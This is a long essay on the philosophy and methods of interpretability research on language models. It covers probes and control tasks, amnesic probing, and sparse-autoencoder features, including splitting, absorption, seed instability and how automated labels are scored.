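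A defender of features can stop the regress by saying that the "Texas" feature doesn't need to understand anything. It stands for Texas because of what activates it and what the rest of the model does with it. I think this answer is right, but it concedes most of what Smith's argument was meant to show, since the feature's meaning then depends on the circuit around it. The regress refutes only the view that a feature has its meaning on its own.

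Smith draws here on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the slogan "no computation without representation" in his essay "Styles of Mental Representation". The slogan implies that whatever a system knows must be written down somewhere inside it. Dennett thought some knowledge is *tacit*, meaning it consists in how the system is disposed to behave.

Suppose we explain how someone picks a legal chess move by saying that they have a picture of the board in their mind. They quite likely do, but they still have to pick a legal move on the imagined board, which is nearly the same problem. We could add a written rule in their mind for how knights move. Then something has to apply that rule, and if applying it takes another written rule, the explanation never ends. At some point there must be a mechanism that moves knights correctly without a written rule.

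Semantic networks already had tacit knowledge in this sense. The canary network didn't contain the rule that a canary inherits the properties of birds; the program applied that rule by following IS-A links. If Smith is right, much of a neural network may be more like that program than like the links.

Smith's most extreme example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because of a search two hundred moves deep. One part of the program scores positions, and researchers can find explicit information there about who is ahead. The choice of A must also be recorded somewhere, but the *reasons* for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model, so the example shows what is possible in principle but isn't evidence about Claude.

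A simpler example, found in actual language models, is the induction head, which Beckmann and Queloz describe as a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. One head marks each token with the token that came before it. When "Harry" appears for a second time, the other head attends to the token marked as following "Harry", which is "Potter", and makes "Potter" more likely as the next word. The heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens. Together, they implement the rule "continue as last time" without needing a feature that represents it.

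Researchers found the induction head, so tacit knowledge can be discovered, although probably not by listing features. This could be a serious limitation for safety, because a list of a model's features could omit a goal that the model's behaviour clearly serves. Similarly, many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but that goal isn't represented anywhere inside them.

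None of this defends the diagrams. Smith compares the strong view to classical AI, except that researchers now look for the propositions inside a trained network instead of writing them by hand. Smith adds that the old programs failed for reasons other than having fewer than 34 million if-statements, a reference to the number of features in Anthropic's largest SAE for one Claude model. If the strong view is false, the model has no such links, so Woods's question about what the links mean applies to anyone who draws them but not to the model.

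In a later review of the essay, Smith thought it had been too cautious and should have had "is wrong" in its title instead of "could be wrong". Smith thought the regress had probably always ruled out any version of the strong hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. A version in which directions are the model's main internal format but need not be interpretable seemed easier to defend, but Smith doubted that too. Smith considered SAEs useful for exploring a model and finding problems, but not for uncovering its true variables.

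### Grindrod's network of neighbours

The philosophy of language led Grindrod to doubt a related idea, that features are the basic parts of meaning. Grindrod and colleagues had argued that language models embody *holism*, the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. A model puts words with similar meanings close together in its vector space, but the coordinates themselves don't matter. Two models capture a word's meaning similarly to the extent that they give it the same nearest neighbours.

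Rebuilding an activation from parts doesn't show that they are parts of a meaning. An SAE reconstructs the activations for "king" by adding up features, which might include *masculine*, *royal*, *leader* and *head-of-family*. This can make a rival view, that the meaning of "king" is composed of such parts, seem unavoidable. Against this view, Grindrod asks us to imagine printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many of the columns would be identical, so we could rebuild some words from pieces of others, but this would teach us nothing about what any word means.

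The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised an older problem, which is that some meanings seem to leave no remainder when a supposed part is taken away. If "red" means *coloured* plus something else, we should be able to take away *coloured* and keep the something else. But whatever picks out red things without help from *coloured* already picks out coloured things, so *coloured* isn't needed as a part. Features make this problem stranger because they come in degrees, and it's hard to say what "king" would mean with *royal* at half strength.

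The parts view still has some support because people can interpret many features, so Grindrod looked at what those features are. For the word "growing" in a sentence near the start of *Moby-Dick*, one SAE had only four features with noticeable activity. They responded to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The "grow" feature accounted for most of the activity, which hardly breaks the meaning of "growing" into simpler ones. A random sample of features from a Google model included ones for salt, air conditioning and pilots' credentials, which don't look like parts of other meanings either.

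Grindrod concludes that features belong alongside words, as further nodes in one large network whose connections represent similarity of meaning. This saves holism, provided the features are countable. Directions form a continuum, so there is always another one between any two. If every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many features, and Grindrod doesn't see how they could form a network of nodes. But we shouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose features are close together in a Claude model.

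Infinity may not be the obstacle, since mathematicians routinely work with infinite networks. Grindrod needs there to be gaps between the meaningful directions, and the examples support this only by appeal to intuition. A model might well use the directions between two shades of blue, and Grindrod accepts that the meaning of "tall" is probably continuous. An SAE's finite list can't settle whether these gaps exist, because the SAE's designers choose the length of the list in advance.

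A network like this would satisfy Woods in one respect, because its only kind of link is similarity, and we know what that means. But similarity links can't represent the fact that a canary sings, or that a dog bit a man. Johnson-Laird's complaint also applies in full, since the network relates words and features only to one another. Grindrod claims only that language models seem to embody this theory of meaning, not that it is the correct one for human language.

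### Where the two cases conflict

Beckmann and Queloz, like Smith, look for a feature's meaning in how it is used, but Smith applies this idea differently. Beckmann and Queloz think the Golden Gate feature has passed its tests and can keep its label. Smith would want to know which circuits the tests covered, and whether the feature is a real part of the computation or just a convenient summary of it produced by the SAE.

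Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't fall clearly on either side. They think the model contains a correct explanation for researchers to find, but they point out that anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. Finding sparse, linear features with one is therefore weak evidence that the model is made of them. They don't insist that features are directions, and compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. They also admit that the enterprise depends on models having few important concepts that people could never understand, which they call a conjecture and don't argue for.

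One could accept the reply from use, give up SAE features, and attach labels to roles in particular circuits instead. The label "keeps track of whether the noun is plural in this sentence" can be tested regardless of what the same direction does in other sentences. But a dictionary of such labels would need a separate entry for each use, and researchers could no longer check a model for dangerous features by reading down a list.

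Researchers should be able to test this disagreement by applying a feature's label to circuits they haven't studied. Suppose they label a feature "plural noun" based on one circuit. If the label also lets them predict what happens when they change the feature in ten other circuits, it is as general as Beckmann and Queloz take it to be. If they have to change the label for each circuit, Smith is right that researchers should start with the circuits.

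## Does a successful probe show what the model represents?

A researcher who trains a probe starts from a word, as Quillian's coder did. The coder could always build a node to fit the word, but a probe for "Texas" can fail. So when a probe succeeds, its label seems justified.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, state the strong form of this assumption, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict the property from the activations. But a probe can be 97% accurate for several reasons. The model may represent the property and use it. The activations may contain information about the property that the model doesn't use. Or the activations may contain only something simpler, such as which word the model has just read, and the probe may have learned from its own training examples how to infer the property from that.

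### Random parts of speech

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to estimate how much a probe could learn by itself. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model, and trained probes to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Then they made up a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary got a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared. If "run" drew the tag for a preposition, it counted as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo had no reason to represent these tags, so a probe could learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

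selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was 97.3% accurate on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its accuracy by memorizing each word's usual part of speech. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer to 10 units, it was still 97.2% accurate on the real tags, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

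The control also affected which layer of ELMo seemed to represent grammar better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify from it.

Other researchers accepted the need for a baseline but objected to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that looked the least selective of those compared, although other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy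 with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, which penalizes a probe that has a lot to memorize.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

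### Present but not needed

A selective probe may still have found something the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs of past-tense sentences, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed all the networks for tense. In one typical comparison, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the past-tense network and 82.9% on the ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing.

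Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it still hardly mattered whether tense had varied in training. They also invented a task in which the right answer depended only on the first letter of a string. They put a "c" at a random later position in half the strings, and a probe detected it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information.

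Beckmann and Queloz argued that a model learns a distinction only if it improves the model's predictions. That may be true of the distinctions that training creates, but a network can also pass on information that training didn't cause it to discard, and a probe doesn't distinguish learned information from information that was only passed on.

Ravichander and colleagues thought that a probe's failure could be more informative than its success. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) therefore works out when a failure is informative. Some failures are not, such as the failure of the Othello probes trained to classify stones as black or white.

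### Taking the property away

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing that property from its activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted the directions it relied on from BERT's final activations. They then trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Next, they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. Because any deletion might do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

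BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

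Removing information about parts of speech greatly reduced BERT's performance, but removing information about where phrases begin did not reduce it. The probe accuracies alone don't show this difference.

This experiment does not show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries, because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random deletion did. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar problem in small models trained on strings of brackets. Deleting certain directions did not harm the models' answers, even though interventions inside the attention mechanism indicated that the models were using those directions.

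### Probes that read but don't steer

Recent experiments confirm that a probe may miss information a model uses and find information it doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts the objects in a picture. In a picture of one object, they replaced that object's activations with those for the same object in a picture of two. In the middle layers this made the network answer "two", although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. In the last layers probes recovered the count from the objects' activations with over 90% accuracy, but replacing them had no effect, presumably because the part of the network that gives the answer had already received the information it uses.

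The training method can also lead a probe to find the wrong direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. They gave the model a name followed by "was born in 19" and checked which decade it predicted. Then they replaced the activation along the probe's direction for a person born in, say, the 1920s with that of someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its answer should move towards the 1980s.

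Intervening with the probe that fitted the data best left the average squared error between the model's decade and the substitute's at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted worse, but intervening with it reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained specifically to change the model's answer did only a little better, at 6.4.

The mathematics explains why. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the probe gives each direction the weight

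w = cov / (var + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance with birth year along that direction, var is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose that a direction the model uses has variance 4 and covariance 1, and that a nearly constant direction has variance 0.0001 and, by chance, covariance 0.0001. Without a penalty their weights are 0.25 and 1, so the probe points mostly along the direction that doesn't matter. With λ/n = 1 the weights become 0.2 and about 0.0001.

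Testing the probe on new people would have exposed this failure, since its error on them was higher than the penalized probe's. But Emneby and colleagues found the same problem in a small transformer, where the useless probe remained more accurate even on new data. They recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions. Their theory covers only probes that predict a number, but most probes give a yes or no.

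In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among the features used by a truth probe. Deleting the SAE features that only the probe relied on changed 6% of the model's answers, while deleting features that the model was also sensitive to changed up to 27%. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network are causally linked to a concept. That role is reasonable, and it is narrower than the one probes had when researchers inferred a model's knowledge directly from probe accuracy.

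### Texas or oil

Suppose now that an intervention works, so the model does use what the probe found. The probe may still have found the wrong property.

Imagine a model with two readings, a and b. Reading a is 1 when the text is about Texas and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for oil. A researcher collects texts about Texas that all happen to be about the oil business, along with other texts that have nothing to do with either. Every activation in the data is then (1, 1) or (0, 0). Here are three possible "Texas" probes:

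score = a

score = b

score = (a + b)/2

All three probes are right about every text in the data, but for a text about oil in Norway, which gives (0, 1), their scores are 0, 1 and ½. A penalty on large weights would favour the average, whose score of ½ is midway between "Texas" and "not Texas". Even if the model had no reading for Texas, the researcher could still get a "Texas" probe from b that was right about every text in the data.

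A control task doesn't help here. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, but a probe that reads b would also have high selectivity because it hasn't memorized anything.

The training program receives a list of ones and zeros, not the word "Texas". If the researcher had called the property "oil" instead, the list would have been the same, and so would the probe. Two concepts with the same extension in the data therefore get the same probe, however much their intensions differ. Carnap's "human being" and "featherless biped" would also get the same probe, unless the data included a featherless biped that isn't human, such as a plucked chicken.

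Real data are less extreme, but the problem is common. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe to recognize horses from the activations of an image network. They then trained a second probe using only pictures without horses, to distinguish those the first probe had mistaken for horses from the rest. They repeated this for 148 concepts. On pictures half of which contained the concept, the normal probes were 81% accurate on average, and the probes trained without the concept were 74% accurate. So most of what a normal probe achieves is possible from things that tend to accompany the concept, such as a field or a fence in the case of horses.

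More varied data would separate Texas from oil, or horses from fences, but no data could separate equilateral triangles from equiangular ones, because every equilateral triangle is equiangular and vice versa. A model might still detect these triangles by comparing sides or by comparing angles. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a way to trace which earlier features produce a probe's score, and such a method could in principle reveal which comparison the model makes. On Woods's procedural view, the two comparisons would differ in meaning.

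### Harding's conditions and the birth-year probe

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrowed the conditions of information, use and misrepresentation from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which sets more demanding tests for them. Harding treats a probe as a stand-in for the way the rest of the model might read the activations. Since nobody knows how the model reads them, an intervention should make every plausible probe for the property give the wrong result, while leaving the results of probes for other properties nearly unchanged.

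The model's output should also change as expected. If we remove the information about whether a subject is singular, a model that gave "is" a high probability should now give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If it switches to "was", we have probably damaged something else.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined case in which BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. BERT may be representing "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then check whether BERT rates the sentence as more acceptable.

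The birth-year result meets some of these demands:

- **Information.** On a scale where always guessing the average year has an error of 1, the error of the penalized probe was 0.25 and that of the other probe 0.07. Both directions carry information about birth year.
- **Use.** Only the penalized probe's direction changed the model's answers, and it did so only in part. Emneby and colleagues swapped the information and did not remove it as Harding asks, but the swap does show that later layers respond to it.
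- **Misrepresentation.** After a swap the model tends to give the wrong decade for the person in the prompt, and the error goes towards the substitute's decade. The state can therefore lead the model into a particular mistake. Harding's own test would start with people whose decade the model already gets wrong, and check whether correcting the state corrects the answer.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition, on the grounds that calling a success "representation" and a failure "misrepresentation" doesn't by itself explain either. The condition is still useful for checking a label, because it predicts which mistakes the model will make.

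The demand to leave other properties alone is harder to meet. People born in the 1920s also tended to go to school, become famous and die in earlier years than people born in the 1980s, so the direction might represent a person's era, from which the model computes a likely birth year. Asking the model when the person died wouldn't rule this out, because changing only the represented birth year might also change the model's answer about the date of death. One could instead check whether the direction tracks birth or fame for people who became famous unusually young or unusually old. Harding allows that when two properties occur together in training and nobody can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the model represents.

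### What the researcher still chooses

McDermott's programmer could call a node HAPPINESS, and nothing in the program would test whether the name was right. A probe for happiness has to predict which texts somebody marked as happy, using texts it wasn't trained on. It would do this equally well if it were named G0034, so it passes part of the renaming test that the old network failed. If it also passes Harding's tests, its name is as well supported as experiments can make it.

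But the researcher still supplies the concept, as Davies and Khakzar note, and decides what counts as an example of it. For instance, Emneby and colleagues used people's true birth years, but could have used the years the model would have given. The type of probe also matters. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite probes that classified Othello squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. Those probes were non-linear, and linear ones had done far worse with the same categories.

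The choice of comparison texts is the easiest one to overlook. If a researcher compares texts about Texas with recipes, a probe for American geography will do as well as one for Texas. It won't if the comparison texts are about Oklahoma. A researcher would report a "Texas" probe in either case, and accuracy might be higher with the recipes, even though that result is weaker evidence that the model represents Texas.

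Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that people carefully examine an unnamed direction produced by an unsupervised method, but rarely question a direction they trained a probe to find.

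## Are dictionary features fixed units with stable meanings?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without specifying which concepts to find. If it still learns a "Texas" feature, then Texas seems to be one of the model's own units, with only the name supplied by the researcher. In that case, a larger dictionary or a new training run should produce the same feature.

Woods doubted that anyone could reduce all the ways of stating a fact to one canonical form. The counterpart for dictionaries would be one right list of features, which would give every activation a single correct description. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find such a list. They don't cite Woods, but they also use the word "canonical", for a set of units that is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves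 nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones).

### Six features or nine

Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Suppose that b is the direction for blue and s the direction for square, that each has length 1, and that they are at right angles. The network's activation for a blue square is then

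x = b + s

The six-feature dictionary rebuilds x from two features, each at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. The nine-feature dictionary needs only one. Its direction, scaled to length 1, is (b + s)/√2, so the feature has to be active at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, which leaves the sparsity penalty to decide between them, and the penalty is 2λ with six features and 1.41λ with nine. (Some SAEs limit how many features can be active instead of penalizing their total activity. The nine come out ahead there too, since they use one feature where the six use two.)

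An SAE with only six features will therefore probably learn colours and shapes, while training pushes a larger SAE towards learning their combinations. This happens even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately, so a larger dictionary can match the network's own units less closely than a smaller one.

If we apply McDermott's renaming test and call the features "blue square" and "blue circle" G1 and G2, their names no longer show that they share a colour. The longer list loses this information, but we can still recover it from the directions, because G1 and G2 are 60 degrees apart, whereas features that share neither colour nor shape are at right angles.

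To see whether real dictionaries behave like this, Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The SAEs ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 features. The researchers added single features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the smaller SAE had been missing the information that the feature captured. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

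The smaller SAEs were incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE did noticeably worse on text where that feature was active. Many other features in the larger SAEs came from feature splitting, in which a feature for mathematics, say, is replaced by one for algebra and one for geometry. But some resembled several features in the smaller SAE at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

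Leask and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of another SAE. It rebuilt each direction from a list of 2,304 parts, using about four at a time. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system split into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

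This is good evidence that the features are not atomic as directions. It is weaker evidence about meaning because, as Grindrod argued with the example of the cut-up sheets of paper, one can often rebuild a thing from pieces that aren't parts of what it means. The small SAE also accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so the list of parts doesn't fully describe the Einstein feature.

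Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. This is the strongest reply available to someone who uses SAEs. It resembles the argument that biologists can study organs or cells without deciding which is the true unit. But every cell in the body belongs to some organ, so the cells fit neatly within the organs, whereas "blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square". A researcher who moves from the small dictionary to the large one gets a different set of divisions as well as finer ones.

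### The S feature that skips "short"

Feature splitting is fairly harmless if one can find all the pieces. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The SAE had two features for words that begin with L, one for a capital L and one for a small l, and a researcher could add them together. Chanin and colleagues also found a worse problem, which they named feature absorption.

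The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE could represent it with two active features, "starts with S" and "short". It can lower its penalty by adding the S direction to the "short" feature and keeping the S feature inactive on that word, so that the S direction isn't counted twice. The penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ, as it did for the blue square, and the reconstruction is still perfect. But absorption needs no extra features to achieve this reduction, whereas the coloured shapes needed three.

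Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from four features. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered them exactly. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE learned an entry for the general feature that stayed inactive whenever the specific one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of setup.

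Researchers trained a linear probe on Gemma for each first letter and looked for the SAE feature closest to each probe. In one dictionary, feature 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S". It scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means that a feature is active on every word beginning with S and no others. In a test prompt, it was active on several words beginning with S but not on "short". Feature 1085, which is for the word "short" itself, was active there instead.

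Feature 1085 pointed only slightly in the direction of the S probe, about a fifth as much as 6510 did, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction. Switching it off made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of 1085 that lay along the S probe, switching the feature off had little effect, so the model had been relying on that part to name the letter.

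They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more of it in larger or sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general feature doesn't activate at all and one specific feature clearly activates in its place.

The canary network stored a general fact only at the general node. Absorption instead copies the general property into the specific feature and leaves an exception in the general one. Brachman complained that networks with too many exceptions couldn't define anything, but people entered those exceptions and anyone could look them up. Nobody entered the exception for "short", and the label "starts with S" doesn't show it. A similar gap in a feature labelled "deception" could matter a great deal.

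One can reply that this is a flaw in the SAE, not the model. The model represents the first letter of "short" in a direction that the probe found easily, so a better dictionary might find it too. The best-known attempt to build one is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and colleagues described in 2025. Its dictionary contains smaller dictionaries, and each has to rebuild the activation by itself. For example, the smallest might be the first few thousand features, the next a longer stretch from the start of the list, and the largest the whole list.

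To see why this helps, suppose the innermost dictionary has a feature for "starts with S" but none for "short". On the word "short", the activation is the sum of two directions of length 1. If the S feature is active, the inner reconstruction misses only one of them, and its squared error is 1. If the S feature is inactive, the reconstruction misses both, and the error is 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the squared error and cuts the sparsity penalty by about 0.59λ, so it raises the total loss unless λ is large. Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption and less splitting, but slightly worse reconstruction.

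This answers much of Chanin and colleagues' complaint, but it doesn't produce a canonical list of features, because the designers still choose how many dictionaries to nest and how large to make each one. They also assume that general features should come first, which suits "starts with S" and "short" better than colours and shapes, since neither colour nor shape is more general than the other.

### Same data, different features

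Researchers can choose a dictionary's size and report it, but they have no reason to prefer one set of random starting numbers for training over another, so the starting numbers should make no difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the random seed, which determines these numbers. Because the order in which an SAE lists its features is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to pair the features of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, and if the angle between the partners was at most about 46 degrees, which is close in a space with thousands of dimensions.

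SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on a layer of the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored highly on an automatic test. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE would have had no feature for the citations and no reason to suspect that one was missing.

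The overlap fell as dictionaries grew, though one would expect it to rise if larger SAEs were getting closer to the true list of features. It rose with longer training, and it was higher for the older ReLU design than for TopK, a newer design that keeps a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, and that one shouldn't expect a universal list of features.

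A later study makes this look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The stable features contributed more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable ones were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by removing four of them for every stable one, and removing the unstable features still did much less harm. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of the unstable features and 32% of the stable ones.

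They also found that the unstable features from different runs filled much the same region of the activation space. A position on a map can be described by how far it is to the north and east, or to the northeast and northwest, but "north" is a unit only in the first description. Something similar seems to happen with the unstable features. The region is a property of the model, but the axes depend on the seed, so a label for one axis doesn't carry over to the next run.

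This is a strong defence of the stable features, though most of the evidence comes from a small model and a dictionary of 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries. Stable features can also be wrong. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so 96 SAEs could all learn an S feature that doesn't fire on "short", and every run could produce all nine coloured shapes. Disagreement between runs shows that at least some of their features depend on the method, but features that recur in every run may depend on it too.

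### Writing and scoring labels

Even a perfectly stable feature needs a label. With tens of thousands of features, nobody can read all the passages that activate them, so researchers usually have a language model read the passages and suggest labels.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes three ways of scoring such a label. In simulation, a language model uses only the label to predict how active the feature will be on each word of a text, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. This takes a lot of compute. In detection, the model uses the label to pick out the passages in a mixed set that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain words marked and judges whether those are the words that activate the feature. All three test whether a label predicts the feature's activity, and the label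 on a HAPPINESS node in a semantic network never had to pass such a test.

But a wrong label can still score very well on a detection test. Suppose a feature activates only on passages about Houston, and its label is "Texas". The test might use 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't. All the Houston passages are about Texas, and perhaps one of the random passages is too, so a judge who relies on the label gets 199 out of 200 right. If the 100 inactive passages were about Dallas and Austin, the same judge would get only 100 right. The test can also miss absorption. If a feature does stand for Texas but doesn't activate on "Dallas", the active passages can't reveal this, and few of the random passages will mention Dallas.

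Thomas Heap and colleagues tried a more drastic check. They took models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced their weights with random numbers of about the same size. The resulting models had learned nothing and couldn't predict the next word. They trained SAEs on these models' activations, had a language model label a sample of 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained models. The scores dropped to about chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input vector with fresh random noise every time the word occurred.

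Many of the labels were probably true even so. A random network preserves information about which word it has just processed, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word, and a label that names the word will be accurate, as Heap and colleagues point out. They also found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models features responded to only one or a few words in every layer.

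The result therefore undermines the inference that features are concepts the model has learned because their average score is high. It is much weaker evidence against the Golden Gate feature, which responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. We have no reason to expect a single feature in a random network to respond to all of these.

Another weakness is requiring a single description for each unit. *NeuronScope* (2026) points out that when a unit responds to several unrelated patterns, one description of them all tends to be vague and fit none of them well. It proposes repeatedly revising descriptions based on how the unit behaves.

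*Semantic Regexes* (2025), by Angie Boggust and colleagues, replaces free English labels for features with a small notation modelled on the patterns programmers use to search text. The notation has separate expressions for an exact string of characters, a word in any of its forms, and a whole field of meaning, along with ways to combine them and restrict them to a context. These labels predicted activations about as accurately as English ones and were shorter and more consistent.

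Woods asked anyone who proposed a notation to list its elements and explain what each kind means, and this approach does something similar. In English, the label "Texas" could mean the string of letters or anything connected with the state. The new notation requires whoever writes the label to choose. It also makes features easier to compare, because two features with the same behaviour are more likely to get the same label. However, a person or a language model must still decide whether the Alamo belongs to a field of meaning called "Texas", and a label for what activates a feature doesn't describe the feature's effect on the model's output.

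### Features against simpler methods

If features were the model's units, they should be good for detecting a concept and for steering the model with it. Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE feature matched the linear probes on the first-letter task. The probes had the advantage of labelled examples, but the task was not a difficult one.

Broader comparisons have had similar results. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering with them in two Gemma models. The best way to steer was to write an instruction in the prompt. One of the best detection methods was a simple one that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAE features weren't competitive at either task. Two months later Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary linear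 probes were better than SAE features at detecting harmful requests, including kinds the probes hadn't seen in training.

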